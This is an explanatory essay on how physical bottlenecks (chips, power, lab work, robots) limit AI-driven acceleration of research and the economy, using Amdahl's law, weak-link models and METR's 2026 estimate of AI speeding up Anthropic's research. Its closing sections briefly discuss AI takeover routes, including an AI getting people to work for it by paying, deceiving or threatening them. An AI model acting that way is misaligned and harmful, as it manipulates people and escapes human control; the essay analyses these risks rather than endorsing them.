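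A company that wants more chips needs someone to make them, build a data centre and connect it to a power supply. A new chip factory takes years to build, and a large grid connection can also take years. The machines that print the finest circuits come from a single Dutch company, ASML. In his slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026) gives ASML as an example of a point where one failure can hold up a whole industry. All this work requires people or machines with hands, though the AI itself doesn't need them.

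Most other sciences depend even more on physical work. *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (Duraisamy, 2025) lists samples from the ocean floor, $10 billion telescopes and factories that engineers must build just to test an idea at scale. A superintelligence might design a better experiment, but it would still have to wait for cells to grow.

### The bottleneck formula

Engineers have a simple formula for how much a faster part speeds up a whole job. They call it Amdahl's law, and it comes from computer design. Suppose a job takes one year and AI can accelerate a share f of it by a factor s. The accelerated part now takes f/s years and the rest still takes 1 − f, so

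speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If a job takes a year and AI does 90% of it 100 times as fast, the remaining 10% still takes about five weeks. The whole job then takes 0.1 + 0.009 = 0.109 years, so it is done only about 9 times as fast.

| Share of work accelerated | 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

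Doing 99% of the work 10 times as fast saves exactly as much time as doing 90% of it 100 times as fast. Once AI is fast, extending it to more of the work usually saves more time than making it faster. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* applies the formula to a project in which reading papers and forming hypotheses take 5% of the time. Doing both 100 times as fast shortens the project by less than 5%.

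The formula assumes that the slow part stays the same size, which may not hold for a very capable AI. A better scientist can often answer a question with fewer experiments. If AI halved the number needed in the 90% example, the slow part would shrink from a tenth of the original job to a twentieth, and the speed-up would rise from about 9 times to about 17 times. Nobody knows how much AI could reduce the number of experiments, and the reduction probably varies a lot between sciences.

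### Weak links

Economists use a similar idea, usually called "weak links". Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) models a laboratory that divides a fixed budget between people and machines. About a third of research spending goes on things other than labour. Jones calculates that if machines became infinitely good at the tasks they already do, research would go 2.25 times as fast. If AI could do only half of those tasks, because the others need microscopes or particle accelerators, research would go 1.44 times as fast.

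The result is very different if AI also takes over the researchers' own tasks. With infinitely good machines, taking over a quarter of those tasks would make research four times as fast, and taking over 90% would make it 225 times as fast. These figures assume that extra work on one task can partly make up for a shortage of another. If it can't do so at all, his formula gives 15 instead of 225. He expects enormous gains in pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all the work is cognitive, and perhaps modest ones in drug development. AI research is mostly software, but its experiments need scarce chips, so it falls somewhere in between.

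In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones applies the idea to the whole economy. He points out that people have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times as productive. A computer can solve equations almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which ones to solve. Software is about 2% of the American economy, so even free and unlimited software would add only around 2% to output. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports one of his illustrative calculations, in which replacing all cognitive labour would raise output by 19%.

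A two-task example shows why the gains are so small. Suppose an economy needs cognitive work A and physical work B, and its output Y follows the rule 1/Y = 1/A + 1/B. If A and B are both 2, output is 1. If AI then makes cognitive work unlimited, 1/A falls to zero, but output rises only to 2. After that, output can grow only as fast as physical work does.

This example leaves out the possibility that AI doing cognitive work will invent better machines for the physical work. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) includes it, using a model in which automation produces ideas and those ideas lead to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, annual growth in the model still reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, incomes in the model become infinite around 2060, but only once machines have taken over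 the last tasks that limit the rest of the economy.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks weak links are the main reason the two groups make such different forecasts. Their disagreement is mostly about dates. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), expects automation to come earlier than the economists do, and so forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the economists' fastest scenario. Historical data can't settle this, since no earlier technology could do most cognitive work.

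### How much AI now speeds up AI research

The best evidence on the research loop comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Its staff studied internal data on models, computing power and employees, and held about 15 interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reported their estimate that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on an index of benchmark results (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's staff guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

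Both numbers are uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models gave 1.4. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning behind the 80%.

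If AI has doubled the pace of AI progress, it has probably sped up the researchers by much more, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Better models come partly from better software and partly from more computing power for training, so software has to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Improving software takes both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers have to work four to nine times as fast, because software speeds up only by the square root of the researchers' speed-up. Allowing for ideas getting harder to find, Cotra estimates that researchers have to work roughly ten times as fast. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about 12.

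Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. But if coding was half of their work and the other half hasn't sped up, research can't have become more than twice as fast, however much code they write.

The bottleneck formula also fits a tenfold speed-up of researchers that doubles overall progress, if f is about 0.56. Even infinitely fast researchers could then raise the pace to only 2.25 times the old one. Cotra's square-root rule has no such ceiling. If software accounts for half of progress, as Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes, and researchers work L times as fast, the overall pace is 0.5 + 0.5√L. The two rules agree about 2026 but not about what comes next:

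| Speed-up of researchers | Overall pace, bottleneck formula | Overall pace, square-root rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 100 times | 2.2 | 5.5 |
| 1,000 times | 2.2 | 16.3 |

Neither column accounts for ideas getting harder to find. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, which is evidence against a ceiling as low as 2.25. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, leads to superintelligence within a year.

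Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that faster researchers give a company a strong reason to buy more computing power for their experiments. In the model he uses, software progress is proportional to (labour)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45, so doubling the computing power alone raises progress by 37%. Once he allows for the extra chips, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. If he is right, the loop already depends heavily on a physical input, and a shortage of chips would slow it. But it would not depend on robots as long as people kept building the factories and data centres.

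People also still do part of the cognitive work. The *Technical primer* published in November 2026 by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that AI agents write code, run experiments and sometimes test their own ideas, while people set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. Under the formula, the need for human judgement could slow the loop before any physical task does.

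### People as the hands

An AI without physical skills could still direct people's physical work. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) suggest that workers could wear phones with cameras and microphones while an AI watched and advised each of them. They estimate that this could make workers about twice as productive and firms about three times as productive. The number of manual workers might also double as people who had lost office jobs looked for other work. Multiplied together, these gains come to a factor of 12, which they round to about 10.

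The estimate is rough, as Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge. It is based on the gap between average workers or firms and the best ones, and advice can close only part of that gap. Some firms do better because they have newer machines, and some workers because they are stronger or have years of practice. People may also refuse to work under constant surveillance, and regulators may forbid it.

Directing workers also takes everyday judgement. The models that tried to deliver butter in 2025 never checked where a missing recipient had gone, and an AI supervisor with the same weakness might keep sending bricks to a site where work had stopped. Workers would notice many such mistakes, but the AI would then depend on people for common sense as well as physical work.

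Extra labour also can't shorten every wait. If half of a construction project's time goes on labour and half on permits, deliveries and drying concrete, ten times as much labour makes the project only 1.8 times as fast. AI companies may not need a tenfold gain for the research loop, though, because they already employ people to install chips and can hire more.

### Robots that build robots

AI could also remove the physical bottleneck by improving robots. Davidson and Hadshar describe an "industrial explosion", in which robot factories build more robots and more factories. They expect it to start after the intelligence explosion and to run more slowly. Once a company has trained a new model, it can run millions of copies immediately, but it would need years to manufacture millions of robots.

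The number of robots in the world last doubled in six years. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively expect a doubling to take about a year with plenty of AI labour but today's physical technology. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses data on American industry to estimate a similar doubling time for the output of a fully automated economy.

Growth could then accelerate as manufacturers learned to make robots more cheaply. At one doubling a year, a million robots would become a billion in ten years. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings, which is within Davidson and Hadshar's range, the same increase would take about five and a half years. They think doublings could eventually take days or weeks, because fruit flies, which have brains and can move around, multiply that fast. But fruit flies don't have to make computer chips, so the comparison shows only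 that fast copying is physically possible, not that a whole industry could do it.

The weak-link argument applies especially strongly to robots, which can multiply without human labour only if machines do every essential job, from mining to chipmaking. If machines do 95% of the work, robots can multiply only as fast as people do the other 5%. Today's robots are far from doing every essential job, and often fail to tidy an unfamiliar living room. AI researchers might find ways for robots to learn from far less data, but they would have to test those methods on real machines.

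Natural resources might run short too. Davidson and Hadshar reply that shortages have never capped economic growth, because people found substitutes or better ways to mine. But people had decades to find these solutions while economies grew by 2% a year, and they would have much less time if the economy doubled every year.

### Arrival, economic change and danger

People who say that AI is "nowhere near" may mean that superintelligence won't arrive soon, that it won't transform the economy soon, or that it won't be dangerous soon. AI's poor physical skills affect these three claims very differently.

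Physical skills have the least effect on when superintelligence arrives, if the word refers to cognitive work. People can build the chips and data centres that the research loop needs, so clumsy robots don't stop it. A shortage of chips or power might stop it, as might a lack of research judgement, and improving robots' physical skills would not fix either problem.

Physical limits have the most effect on the economy. New medicines would still need clinical trials, and better-designed houses would still have to be built. Superintelligence could therefore exist for years before most people's material lives changed much. The delay would be shorter if AI-directed workers or self-copying robots had the effects that Davidson and Hadshar expect.

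Charles Jones argues that weak links slow the benefits of AI but "may actually speed up the risks". Doubling the output of a power grid with 100 essential parts may require improving all of them, but an attacker can shut the grid down by breaking just one. An AI that was superhuman at software could help someone hack the financial system, which requires no physical skill. An AI can also supply knowledge for making biological weapons, but somebody still has to do the laboratory work.

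Physical limits offer more protection against an AI that wanted to replace humanity. It would need electricity and chips, which for now depend on human workers. Davidson and Hadshar note that many routes to an AI takeover involve controlling new physical infrastructure, so slow progress in robotics would probably delay those routes. Slow progress would do less to stop an AI that could get people to work for it by paying, deceiving or threatening them.

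The AI Security Institute raises a more immediate concern, that automated research could produce dangerous capabilities faster than anyone can test for them or develop safeguards. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.
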